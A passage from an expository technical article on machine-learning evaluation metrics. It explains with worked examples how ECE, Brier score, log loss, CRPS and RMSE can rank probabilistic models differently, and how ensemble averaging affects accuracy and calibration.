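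Accuracy is also unaffected by information that never changes the top answer. Suppose the chances of "yes" were 0.9 and 0.6 instead of 0.9 and 0.4. One model gives the true probabilities and another gives 0.75 every time. Both always answer "yes", are right on 75% of inputs and have an ECE of zero, but the first has a log loss of 0.499 and the second 0.562. The difference would matter to someone who acts only when the chance of "yes" is above 0.8, since they would never act if they used the constant forecast.

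### Why ECE isn't calibration loss

ECE is closer to its counterpart in the log loss, the calibration loss. Refinement doesn't affect ECE, so B can have a perfect score. But ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy as a plain difference, whereas calibration loss uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows very quickly when a forecast is wrongly close to 0 or 1. A's ECE is about twice C's, but its calibration loss is 16 times C's.

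ECE and calibration loss can even rank two models' calibration in opposite orders. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.999 in the 0.9 group and 0.4 in the other would have an ECE of 0.05, below C's 0.125, but its calibration loss would be 0.183, more than four times C's. As Plaud and colleagues point out, the average absolute gap that ECE estimates isn't the calibration term of a proper score. Subtracting a model's ECE from its log loss therefore doesn't give its refinement loss.

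ECE also groups cases differently from the split of the log loss. It puts A's forecasts of 0.99 for "yes" and 0.99 for "no" in the same bin because their top-class confidence is the same, while the split keeps them apart because the forecasts are different. Combining them doesn't change A's ECE here, because A is overconfident in both groups, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy don't cancel.

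The split is harder to calculate for a real network than for these three models. A network usually gives nearly every input a slightly different forecast, so each group would contain a single case. The observed frequency in each group would be 0 or 1, so the refinement loss would be zero and all of the log loss would appear to be calibration loss. Researchers therefore have to estimate how frequency varies with the forecast, for example by fitting a smooth curve to separate data, and the estimated split depends on that curve.

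### Lost information and randomness

Refinement loss itself has two sources. The model may have thrown away information that was in the inputs, or the outcome may be random even for someone who uses the inputs perfectly. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate the two. With X for the input, Y for the outcome and S for the forecast, their result for log loss is

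$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KL}(c(S)\,\|\,S)\bigr] + I(Y; X \mid S) + H(Y \mid X)$$

The term $I(Y; X \mid S)$ is the information about the outcome that is in the input but not in the forecast. The entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the input is known.

In the example, the remaining uncertainty is 0.499 nats for all three models because they have the same inputs. A and C lose no information. B loses 0.148 nats, which is a little under a quarter of its refinement loss. The rest is due to the task, so a high refinement loss alone is not evidence of a bad model.

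Recalibration can't recover lost information, because inputs that had the same forecast before still have the same one afterwards. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado tested this with the Brier score on simulated data with known true probabilities. They compared a logistic regression on one of two features, a logistic regression on both, and a model whose forecasts they had rounded to a few values. Recalibration brought the calibration loss of all three close to zero and left the lost information essentially unchanged. Using both features cut the lost information substantially, and rounding increased it.

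In practice, recalibration may not remove even the calibration loss, because the true frequency for each forecast is unknown. The same paper reports the effect of fitting recalibration curves to models that predict whether borrowers in a well-known German data set are good credit risks. Recalibration lowered the log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55 but raised that of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) from 0.52 to 0.63. An improvement is guaranteed only when the true frequencies are known, because an estimated curve can introduce larger errors than it removes.

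The randomness in $H(Y \mid X)$ is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Suppose half the cases in the 0.4 group have a 0.7 chance of "yes" and the other half have a 0.1 chance, and some unrecorded measurement would tell them apart. Adding that measurement to the inputs would lower the best possible log loss from 0.499 to 0.397.

On real data, nobody knows the true probabilities, so separating lost information from randomness requires a stand-in for them. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a more powerful reference model. Any information that the reference model also misses counts as randomness.

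### Does a lower Brier score mean better calibration?

The Brier score splits the same way as log loss, but people often treat it as a measure of calibration alone. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes it as a calibration metric, with "lower scores meaning that the model is well calibrated". *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a score of 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration, but also notes that the score combines accuracy with calibration.

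A model can have a better Brier score than another and still be less well calibrated. If we score only the probability of "yes", model B's Brier score is 0.228 and model C's is 0.181 (lower is better), but B is perfectly calibrated and C is not. C scores better because distinguishing between the groups lowers its score by 0.063, while its calibration loss adds only 0.016.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) reports a simulation of 1,000 patients whose true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Predictions equal to the true risks had a median Brier score of 0.166. Adding 0.1 to every prediction raised this to 0.176, and so did adding or subtracting 0.1 at random. Yet the constant error made the predictions overstate the average risk by nearly 0.1, while the random error left the average correct.

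The scores are equal because each error adds 0.01, but to a different part of the split, so you can't tell which error occurred from the Brier score alone. Adding 0.1 to every prediction still gives patients with different risks different predictions, but the predictions are too high, so the extra 0.01 is calibration loss. With the random error, patients who receive a prediction of 0.5 are an even mixture of people with risks of 0.4 and 0.6. On average, half of them will have the outcome, so the prediction is still calibrated (except near 0 and 1, where the simulation cuts predictions off). The extra 0.01 is lost information, because both groups receive the same prediction.

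Comparing scores across different populations is even more misleading. Hoessly also simulated outcomes from models of osteoporosis and smoking based on US health survey data. Osteoporosis predictions that were 0.1 too high for everyone had a median Brier score of 0.064, while perfect smoking predictions scored 0.168. Only 7% of the people surveyed had osteoporosis, so this error more than doubled the average predicted risk. The score was still low because outcomes are less uncertain when a condition is rare.

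If two models have the same refinement, the one with the lower Brier score is better calibrated. A model and its recalibrated version have the same refinement as long as recalibration maps different forecasts to different values. Two separately trained models generally differ in refinement.

### A real counterpart

The pattern in the three-model example also appears in real data. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) compared methods that turn a large collection of decision trees into a short list of if-then rules, so that people can see how the model reaches its answers. Each rule gives a probability for each class. The comparison covered 23 public data sets, with 15 held-out evaluations on each.

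The table shows results for rules extracted from random forests. It reports macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 measures how good the top answers are, giving rare classes the same weight as common ones. The Brier score here is summed over all classes.

| Method | Macro-F1 | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleCOSI+ | **0.834** | 0.090 | 1.900 | 0.228 |
| DefragTrees | 0.545 | **0.040** | 0.656 | 0.351 |
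| RCProb | 0.828 | 0.062 | **0.443** | **0.210** |
| inTrees | 0.778 | 0.068 | 0.721 | 0.252 |

DefragTrees is the counterpart of model B. It has the lowest ECE of the four, and its ECE is also lower than that of a single decision tree Obregon included for comparison. But its log loss is about 1.5 times RCProb's, and its Brier score is the worst in the table. Across random forests and a second type of tree ensemble, DefragTrees had an average confidence of 0.723 and an accuracy of 0.717. RCProb was more overconfident but also much more accurate, with an average confidence of 0.910 and an accuracy of 0.861.

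DefragTrees seems to have lost refinement because it used few rules. It averaged 3.2 rules per model, compared with 20 for RCProb, so it could divide the cases into only about three groups. Its macro-F1 was low even though its accuracy was above 70%, which suggests that it often just predicted the most common class.

RuleCOSI+ resembles model A. Its top answers were the best by a small margin, but 73% of its rules, excluding the default rule for cases no other rule covers, gave their class a probability of exactly 1. A single miss by such a rule would make the log loss infinite. To prevent this, the study replaced zero probabilities with a cutoff of $10^{-15}$, so each miss contributes a loss of 34.5 nats. The log loss of 1.900 therefore depends partly on the cutoff. The Brier score needs no cutoff, and on it RuleCOSI+ is only slightly behind RCProb.

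Some of these leads are less certain than others. RuleCOSI+ and RCProb did not differ significantly in macro-F1, though RCProb's ECE was significantly lower in a direct comparison. ECE did not differ significantly in a test across all four methods and the single tree, so DefragTrees' lead in ECE is uncertain. RCProb was significantly better than DefragTrees on log loss, Brier score and macro-F1. Choosing DefragTrees for its ECE would therefore have meant accepting a model that was worse on those three scores for a calibration gain that may have been noise.

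Even a real gain in calibration would be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, point out that a forecaster can always make the calibration score as small as they like, even without knowing anything about the events. They recommend testing forecasters by the Brier score instead, because it includes refinement, which reflects expertise.

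## Would another proper scoring rule rank the models the same way?

The Brier score and log loss, both strictly proper, rank models A, B and C in the same order, with C first and A last. But they disagree on whether A is better than a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. A has a much worse log loss than that model but a slightly better Brier score, 0.245 against 0.250.

Strict propriety guarantees only that the true probabilities get the best expected score. It doesn't determine which of two wrong forecasts scores better. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) stress that, for networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, strictly proper scores share an optimum but can rank imperfect models differently. Machete (2011) quotes Savage's 1971 remark that any grounds for choosing among scoring rules must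 come from how real forecasters depart from the ideal.

### Proper scores as sums over decisions

Suppose a town must decide whether to grit its roads before a possible frost. Gritting when no frost comes costs t, and failing to grit before a frost costs 1 − t. If the chance of frost is p, the expected cost is (1 − p)t with gritting and p(1 − t) without it, so gritting has the lower expected cost whenever p is above t. With t = 0.1, an untreated frost costs nine times as much as wasted grit, so the town should grit whenever the chance of frost is above 10%.

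If the town follows a forecast s, and y is 1 for frost and 0 for none, it pays

$$L_t(s, y) = \begin{cases} 1-t & \text{if } y = 1 \text{ and } s < t \\ t & \text{if } y = 0 \text{ and } s \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Like accuracy, this cost is a proper score but not a strictly proper one.

Other towns have other costs and so other thresholds. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, use a result that goes back to a 1989 paper by Schervish: every proper score for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted sum of these costs over all thresholds,

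$$S(s, y) = \int_0^1 w(t)\, L_t(s, y)\, dt$$

The weight w(t) is never negative, and the score is strictly proper if the weight is positive on every interval. Proper scores differ only in how they weight the thresholds:

| Score | Weight at t | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.1 | At t = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| Brier score | constant | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Error rate | all at t = 0.5 | all | none | none |

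To check the entry for log loss, suppose the frost comes. Every threshold above s then contributes 1 − t, and the sum is

$$\int_s^1 \frac{1-t}{t(1-t)}\, dt = \int_s^1 \frac{dt}{t} = -\ln s$$

With a constant weight of 2, the same integral gives (1 − s)², which is the Brier score.

As the table shows, log loss depends so heavily on probabilities near 0 and 1 because its weight grows without limit towards both ends, where the two mistakes are most unequal in severity. Suppose an event happens. Lowering its forecast probability from 0.6 to 0.5 adds 0.182 to the log loss, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.303, almost 13 times as much. Under the Brier score, the change from 0.6 to 0.5 adds about five times as much as the change from 0.01 to 0.001.

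Merkle and Steyvers work with a family of scores whose weight is

$$w(t) = t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}$$

Setting both parameters to 0 gives log loss, and setting both to 1 gives half the Brier score. As the two parameters increase together, the weight concentrates around 0.5 and the score's ranking of forecasts approaches that of the error rate. Unequal parameters shift the weight to one side. With α = 30 and β = 90, most of it lies near 0.25. That score is strictly proper, but it gives practically equal results for constant forecasts of 0.85 and 0.5 because little of the weight lies between them.

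If one model has a lower loss than another at every decision threshold, every proper score for yes-or-no outcomes ranks it higher. Two proper scores can rank a pair of models differently only if each model has the lower loss at some thresholds.

### One hundred cases

Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Model X gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 on every question. Model Y gives the true answer a probability of 0.95 on 95 questions and one in a million on the other five.

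| Score | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **1.00** | 0.95 |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0.400 | **0.0025** |
| Log loss | **0.511** | 0.740 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | **0.052** |

X is never wrong, but its confidence never exceeds 60%. Y is usually right and confident, and its average confidence of 0.9525 nearly equals its accuracy. Each of Y's five mistakes adds 13.8 nats to its total log loss, and together they account for 93% of it. Each mistake adds 1 to Y's total Brier score, the most any mistake can add.

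We can find where the scores diverge by comparing the two models' losses at each threshold. We assume that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that Y's mistakes are split evenly between them.

| Thresholds | Better model | Margin in Brier score | Margin in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | X | 0.0100 | 0.0203 |
| 0.05 to 0.4, and 0.6 to 0.95 | Y | 0.1225 | 0.3326 |
| below 0.05, and above 0.95 | X | 0.0049 | 0.5410 |
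| All | | Y by 0.1076 | X by 0.2287 |

X's advantage at the extreme thresholds is negligible under the Brier score but outweighs everything else under log loss. Accuracy also favors X, because it uses only the threshold of 0.5, which lies in the narrow middle band where X makes no mistakes.

The ranking by log loss also depends on how small Y's smallest probabilities are. If Y had given the true answer a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million in the five bad cases, its log loss would have been 0.394, lower than X's. The same change would have moved Y's Brier score by only 0.0001. The two models tie on log loss when that probability is about one in 10,000.

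### Is so harsh a penalty a fault?

Reinhard Selten objected that the log score is unbounded. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), he proposes the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, for comparing theories that predict probabilities. He proves that only this rule, and versions of it that are rescaled or shifted by a constant, have four properties he considers desirable.

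The two rules also differ in symmetry. Reporting 0.001 when the true probability is 0.5 raises the average log loss by 2.76 nats above its minimum, while reporting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.001 raises it by only 0.69 nats. Either error raises the average Brier score by 0.249. Someone who thinks the penalty should stay the same when the forecast and the true probability are swapped has a reason to prefer the Brier score.

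However, Merkle and Steyvers cite Johnstone, who considers the harshness a merit because log loss matches the fortunes of a gambler who divides all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to a model's probabilities. In each case, the stake on the right answer doubles and the other is lost. Starting with one dollar, a gambler who follows X has about 83 million dollars after 100 cases, while one who follows Y has about one cent. A gambler who ever bets nothing on the outcome that occurs is ruined for good, so the log loss should be infinite in that case.

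The ratio between their fortunes, about 8.5 billion, is also the ratio between the probabilities that X and Y gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. Statisticians call it a likelihood ratio and use it to measure how strongly data favor one model over another. The Brier score reverses this order here. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, compared how these three strictly proper scores rank forecasters once the outcome is known, and concluded that the quadratic and spherical scores do this poorly compared with the log score. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities.

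Defenders of the log score also appeal to its locality. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* proves that it is the only local proper rule, without assuming, as the earlier derivation did, that the scoring formula is smooth.

Both sides agree about how the score behaves but disagree about whether a forecaster should be held to an extreme probability. Holding a gambler to one is easier to defend than holding a network to one when nobody has checked its outputs at one in a million. In the example, five misses in 100 cases would be strong evidence against a stated risk of either one in a thousand or one in a million, yet the ranking depends on which of the two Y gave.

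### Do real rankings change?

For a long time researchers thought that the choice of score hardly mattered in practice. Staël von Holstein wrote in 1970 that different rules lead to "essentially the same rankings" of forecasters. Merkle and Steyvers, who quote him, tested this on forecasts of world events that members of the public entered on a website. More than 1,000 people took part, but they chose their own questions, so few answered the same ones. The comparison covers ten people who all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions.

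The rank correlation between the Brier score and log loss was 0.15, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One forecaster came third by Brier score but last by log loss, after making extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. The winner by log loss came fourth by Brier score. Under a third proper score (α = 9 and β = 3), which gives most weight to high probabilities, the forecaster who came sixth by Brier score won.

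Leaving out the forecaster who fell from third to last raises the correlation only to 0.38, so one person's extreme forecasts don't explain the whole disagreement. But the sample is small, with ten people and 21 questions, and Merkle and Steyvers say the correlations might change less with more forecasters. The result shows that large reversals can happen, but it doesn't show how common they are.

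Overconfidence explains many reversals, but Foster and Hart show that reversals can occur even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. In their example, an event happens on five of ten days. One forecaster reports 0.2 on five days and 0.8 on the other five, and the event happens once in the first group and four times in the second. Another forecaster is certain and correct on four days and reports 0.5 on the other six, and the event happens on three of those six. Both are perfectly calibrated, so all of their loss is refinement loss.

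| Score | Reports of 0.2 and 0.8 | Reports of 0, 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, summed over both outcomes | 0.32 | **0.30** |
| Spherical loss | **0.1754** | 0.1757 |
| Log loss | 0.500 | **0.416** |
| Accuracy | **0.80** | 0.70 |

The first two rows are Foster and Hart's figures, and the last two are calculated from the same ten days. The forecaster who reports 0.2 and 0.8 has a lower loss only at thresholds between one third and two thirds. The spherical score weights a threshold of 0.5 almost three times as heavily as 0 or 1, which is just enough to put that forecaster ahead. Accuracy uses only the 0.5 threshold, so it also favors that forecaster. Neither forecaster is more refined than the other in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense, so calibration alone can't make the scores agree.

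Good calibration carries over between bounded proper scores. Foster and Hart prove that the calibration loss under any bounded proper score is at most a constant times the square root of the calibration loss under the Brier score. Log loss is unbounded, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If a model gives a probability of 0 to events that happen once in a thousand cases, its Brier calibration loss on those cases is a millionth, but its log calibration loss is infinite.

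### Log score against root mean squared error

The root mean squared error (RMSE), the usual substitute for accuracy when outcomes are continuous, uses only the mean of the predictive distribution. Like accuracy, it is proper but not strictly proper, because all distributions with the same mean get the same RMSE. The log score also depends on the width and shape of the distribution.

For Gaussian forecasts with a fixed variance v, the average log loss is

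$$\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi v) + \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{2v}$$

This is lowest when the predicted variance v equals the squared RMSE. A model with accurate means can therefore score worse than one with poor means if its predicted variance is wrong.

Deshpande and colleagues constructed a case in which the log score and RMSE rank two models differently. They generated 100 points from a sine wave with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 and fitted two Gaussian processes, which are models that place a probability distribution over whole curves. The first assumed a repeating pattern and recovered the wave well, but its noise variance was fixed at 1.6. For the second, they fitted all the settings to the data, but its predictions missed the wave and were close to zero everywhere. On 10,000 test points, the first model had an RMSE of 0.355 and the second had an RMSE of 0.737, yet the second had a substantially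 higher log score.

The reversal comes entirely from the variance of 1.6 that the experimenters imposed. With that variance, the formula gives the model that fitted the wave, whose RMSE is 0.355, a log loss of about 1.19. A model with an RMSE of 0.737 can get 1.11 if its variance is right. With the right variance, the model that fitted the wave would have had a log loss of about 0.38, far better than the other model's.

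Their other example avoids that objection because it fits every free parameter by maximum likelihood to 100,000 points. The true outcomes lie around a straight line with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. One model has the right line but assumes Gaussian noise, while the other correctly assumes Laplace noise but has an intercept constrained to be 0.45 too high.

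| Model | Log score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Right line, Gaussian noise | −1.420 | **1.000** |
| Wrong line, Laplace noise | **−1.389** | 1.025 |

Sampling error can't explain the disagreement. With 395,000 test points, the standard error of each log score is 0.002, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two RMSEs don't overlap. Relative to the best possible log score here, −1.347, the wrong noise lowers the score by 0.073 nats and the wrong line lowers it by 0.042. The wrong noise doesn't affect RMSE.

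Neither gap is large, but the two scores can diverge without limit. Deshpande et al. point out that two distributions can be close in Kullback-Leibler divergence while their means are arbitrarily far apart. Suppose outcomes follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model predicts that distribution but moves 1% of the probability to values around 1,000. This lowers its log score by only 0.01 nats, because the density near the actual outcomes falls by 1%. But the mean of its forecast becomes 10, and its RMSE rises from 1 to about 10.

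### Log score against CRPS

The CRPS is a strictly proper score that takes distance into account. For a forecast whose cumulative distribution function is F, meaning that F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than x,

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}(y \le x)\bigr)^2\, dx$$

At each value of x, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most x, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all possible cut-offs. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one value.

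Like the Brier score, the CRPS also penalizes confident mistakes only mildly. Suppose two Gaussian temperature forecasts both miss by one degree, one with a standard deviation of 1 degree and the other with 0.1. The wide forecast has a CRPS of 0.60 and a log loss of 1.4, while the narrow one has a CRPS of 0.94 and a log loss of 48.6. The wide forecast does better on both scores, but averaged over 100 days, this one miss would add almost half a nat to the narrow forecaster's log loss and less than a hundredth of a degree to its CRPS.

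Landsgesell and colleagues study the CRPS as one member of a family of "energy scores", which for single-value forecasts reduce to the average of the absolute error raised to a power β. The CRPS has β = 1, and β = 2 gives the squared error. In a constructed example with five models, one is always wrong by 0.1, and another is perfect except in a small region where it is wrong by 2. The model with rare large errors ranks first at β = 0.2, but at β = 2 it ranks fourth and the model that is always wrong by 0.1 ranks first.

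When Landsgesell's group fine-tuned TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, on energy scores with different values of β, training on a score often didn't make the model the best on that score. The version trained with β = 0.5 ranked among the best at every value they tested, while versions trained with larger values didn't consistently rank best at the values they were trained on. The experiments don't isolate the cause. Across the models in their benchmark, scores based on density agreed more with one another than with the energy scores.

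Log loss and CRPS also rank Bayesian models differently in one comparison. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bayesian-TPNN, a Bayesian neural network built as a sum of simpler functions that people can inspect. The paper compares it with BART, a Bayesian sum of decision trees, and mBNN, a Bayesian neural network that learns which of its nodes to keep. The table shows the results on four regression data sets, with the variation over five random splits in brackets. Lower is better throughout.

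| Data set | Score | Bayesian-TPNN | BART | mBNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | CRPS | **1.372** (0.19) | 1.384 (0.18) | 1.399 (0.16) |
| | Log loss | 2.260 (0.16) | 2.261 (0.16) | **2.226** (0.16) |
| Boston | CRPS | **2.202** (0.23) | 2.623 (0.25) | 3.144 (0.39) |
| | Log loss | 3.411 (0.37) | **3.400** (0.42) | 3.488 (0.26) |
| Mpg | CRPS | **1.510** (0.43) | 1.553 (0.27) | 2.142 (0.42) |
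| | Log loss | **2.511** (0.21) | 2.530 (0.20) | 2.710 (0.24) |
| Servo | CRPS | 0.194 (0.01) | 0.202 (0.02) | **0.185** (0.02) |
| | Log loss | 0.836 (0.10) | 0.849 (0.08) | **0.321** (0.08) |

The winner changes with the score on Abalone and Boston. On Abalone, mBNN is last by CRPS and first by log loss, and RMSE gives a third order, with Bayesian-TPNN first, mBNN second and BART last. But most of these gaps are much smaller than the figures in brackets. BART leads in log loss on Boston by 0.011, while the bracketed figures are about 0.4. The paper calls the bracketed figures in its RMSE table standard errors but doesn't label the ones shown here. Whether or not these are also standard errors, they give little reason to believe that the order by log loss on these two data sets would hold on new splits.

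The Servo dataset may be more informative, although the scores agree on the winner. mBNN leads Bayesian-TPNN by 0.515 nats in log predictive density, so its typical density at the actual outcome was about 1.7 times as high. That lead is several times the variation. By CRPS the lead is only 0.009, which is less than the variation, so a reader who saw only the CRPS would call the models equal.

### Rounded outcomes and unlimited densities

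Unlike a probability, a density has no upper limit. Deshpande's group cites two 2005 papers, one by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues and one by Kohonen and Suomela, showing that a model can exploit this when it gives continuous forecasts for discrete data.

Suppose a weather station records temperatures in whole degrees, and ten values are equally likely. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the ten degrees has a density of 0.1 everywhere and a log score of −2.30. Another model puts the same probability in ten spikes, each 0.01 degrees wide and centred on a whole number. The density inside each spike is 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the log score is +2.30. With spikes a millionth of a degree wide, it is +11.5. Each tenfold narrowing adds 2.30 nats, although the probability the model gives to each whole degree stays the same. The CRPS barely changes once the spikes are narrow, because it depends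 on how much probability lies on each side of a value, not on the density.

If even one exact value recurs in the data, a model can raise its average log score without limit. Daily rainfall, for example, is exactly zero on many days, so a model can keep raising its score by narrowing a spike at zero, without changing its forecasts for wet days. The outcome in the Abalone dataset, a count of shell rings, is also discrete. A flexible forecast can put a spike on each whole number, which a Gaussian can't, so comparing the two by log density would partly measure whether the flexible model had fitted spikes to the whole numbers.

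The remedy is to score the probability of the recorded value instead of its density. For a temperature recorded as 20, that is the probability the model gives to the interval from 19.5 to 20.5. Both models in the example give every such interval a probability of 0.1, so both get a log score of −2.30.

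## What does averaging over weights do to each score?

The examples so far apply to any probabilistic model. Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles differ from point-estimate networks in that they average the probabilities predicted under several weight settings. We call each setting a member, whether it came from a posterior or a separate training run. Averaging can't make the log score worse than the members' average log score, but it can lower accuracy and raise ECE.

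### The gain in log score

Let $q_m$ be the probability that member m gave to the outcome that occurred, and let $\bar q$ be the average of these probabilities over M members. As in the proof of Gibbs' inequality, we can use the fact that ln t is never greater than t − 1:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\frac{q_m}{\bar q} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\frac{q_m}{\bar q}-1\right) = 0$$

Moving $\ln\bar q$ to the other side gives

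$$\ln \bar q \;\ge\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln q_m$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss (one whose graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points), the loss of an average is at most the average loss. The two sides are equal only when every member gave the outcome the same probability. Because the inequality holds for every case, it holds for any test set, and it holds for densities too. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, call the expected difference between the two sides the averaging gain.

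Suppose three members give the true answer to a yes-or-no question probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Their average log score is −1.108. The averaged probability is 0.433, which has a log score of −0.836, a gain of 0.272 nats. But two of the three members scored −0.511, which is better than the averaged prediction. Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the averaged prediction scores at least as well as the members do on average.

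The gain depends on how much the members disagree. Averaging the 16 networks that Sommer and colleagues trained on Imagenette gained 0.71 nats, which doubled the typical probability of the right class. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a typical increase of about 20% on classic image benchmarks, but less than 1% for networks that classify the nodes or other parts of a graph.

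For the log score, the gain also depends on the outcome. If the other answer had been true in the example, the members would have given it 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and the gain would have been only 0.078 nats. The Brier score improves by 0.111 either way. McAfee and Barnes (2025) explain in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* that the Brier gain equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes, so it can be calculated before the outcome is known. They trained ensembles to forecast El Niño in climate simulations. As they added members, this variance rose, and both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates improved, levelling off at about 10 to 20 members.

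Jensen's inequality applies only to the networks being averaged, but researchers usually compare a Bayesian neural network with a separately trained point-estimate network. The Bayesian network's log score is the average log score of its posterior draws plus the gain from averaging. If the draws score worse on average than the point-estimate network by more than that gain, the point-estimate network has the better log score.

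### Accuracy can fall

In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, two of the three members give the right answer. The three probabilities average 0.433, which is below one half, so the averaged prediction is wrong even though its log score is better than the members' average log score.

This could happen on every question in a test set. If the members take turns giving the true answer a probability of 0.1, each has an accuracy of two thirds and the averaged prediction has an accuracy of zero, although a majority vote would be right every time. The opposite can also happen. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 for the true answer, only one member in three is right, but the averaged prediction is right, with a probability of 0.567.

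Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to the error because the error isn't convex. It stays at 1 until the probability of the true answer passes one half, then drops to 0.

*Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) shows that adding a member to an ensemble never raises the expected loss if the loss is convex. The error rate behaves differently. Once an ensemble is large enough, adding members keeps lowering the error rate on cases where an unlimited number of members would give the right answer, and keeps raising it on cases where they would give the wrong one. A test set usually contains both kinds of case, so accuracy on it may rise or fall.

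They demonstrate this with a network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless growths in photographs of skin. The members are copies of one network with different random parts switched off, a technique called dropout. As the number of members grew, the log loss fell steadily, but accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that unlimited averaging would classify correctly and fell on the others.

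### Averaging calibrated members

Averaging can also spoil calibration. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and two members each rely on a different signal that is right 80% of the time. The signals' errors are independent given the true answer. Each member gives its signal's answer a probability of 0.8, so both members are perfectly calibrated.

The signals agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). When they agree, the averaged prediction is 0.8, but the shared answer is right 0.64/0.68 = 94% of the time, because it is wrong only when both signals are wrong. In the other 32% of cases, the average is 0.5, which is the correct probability.

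| Forecast | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Calibration loss | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either member | 0.80 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Average of the two | 0.80 | 0.096 | 0.429 | 0.055 | 0.374 |
| Both signals combined by Bayes' rule | 0.80 | 0 | 0.374 | 0 | 0.374 |

Accuracy doesn't change, log loss improves and ECE gets worse. Unlike either member alone, the averaged prediction distinguishes cases where the signals agree from cases where they don't. This lowers the refinement loss by 0.126 nats, and the new calibration loss cancels less than half of that. Someone who chose by ECE would keep a single member and lose the improvement. Recalibrating the average would recover the cancelled part, and only requires replacing 0.8 with 0.94.

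Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, explain why the ensemble is underconfident. Each member gives its own top class at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's top class, so the ensemble's confidence can't exceed the members' average confidence. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so an ensemble that improves on that accuracy must be underconfident. In the example, accuracy stays at 0.80 but average confidence falls to 0.704, which gives an ECE of 0.096. Wu and Gales also found that averaging calibrated networks produced underconfident predictions on CIFAR-100.

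Statisticians had studied the same operation for decades under the name "linear pool", as a way to combine expert opinions. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that any weighted average of distinct calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated, provided at least two have positive weight. It adds that such an average lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are too far from 0 and 1.

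For continuous outcomes, the averaged distribution is too wide. Suppose the temperature is the sum of three independent influences, each with variance 1. One forecaster knows the first influence, another knows the second, and nobody knows the third. Each forecaster correctly states a variance of 2 around their own mean. The mean of the averaged distribution is halfway between theirs and has a mean squared error of 1.5. But the variance of the averaged distribution is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means, or 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Disagreement between the forecasters reduces the error by 0.5 and increases the stated variance by the same amount.

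Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) give a general proof in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that if you average calibrated forecasts, too few outcomes land in the tails of the averaged forecast, unless the members always agree. For each forecast, take the probability it gave to values no greater than the actual outcome. If the forecast is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many cases. The averaged forecast's probability is the average of the members' probabilities, so it clusters towards the middle when they disagree.

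The two-signal example is too simple to show where a real ensemble will be miscalibrated. In it, the averaged prediction is wrong only when the members agree. But Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that deep ensembles were less calibrated on inputs where their members disagreed more.

### Averaging overconfident members

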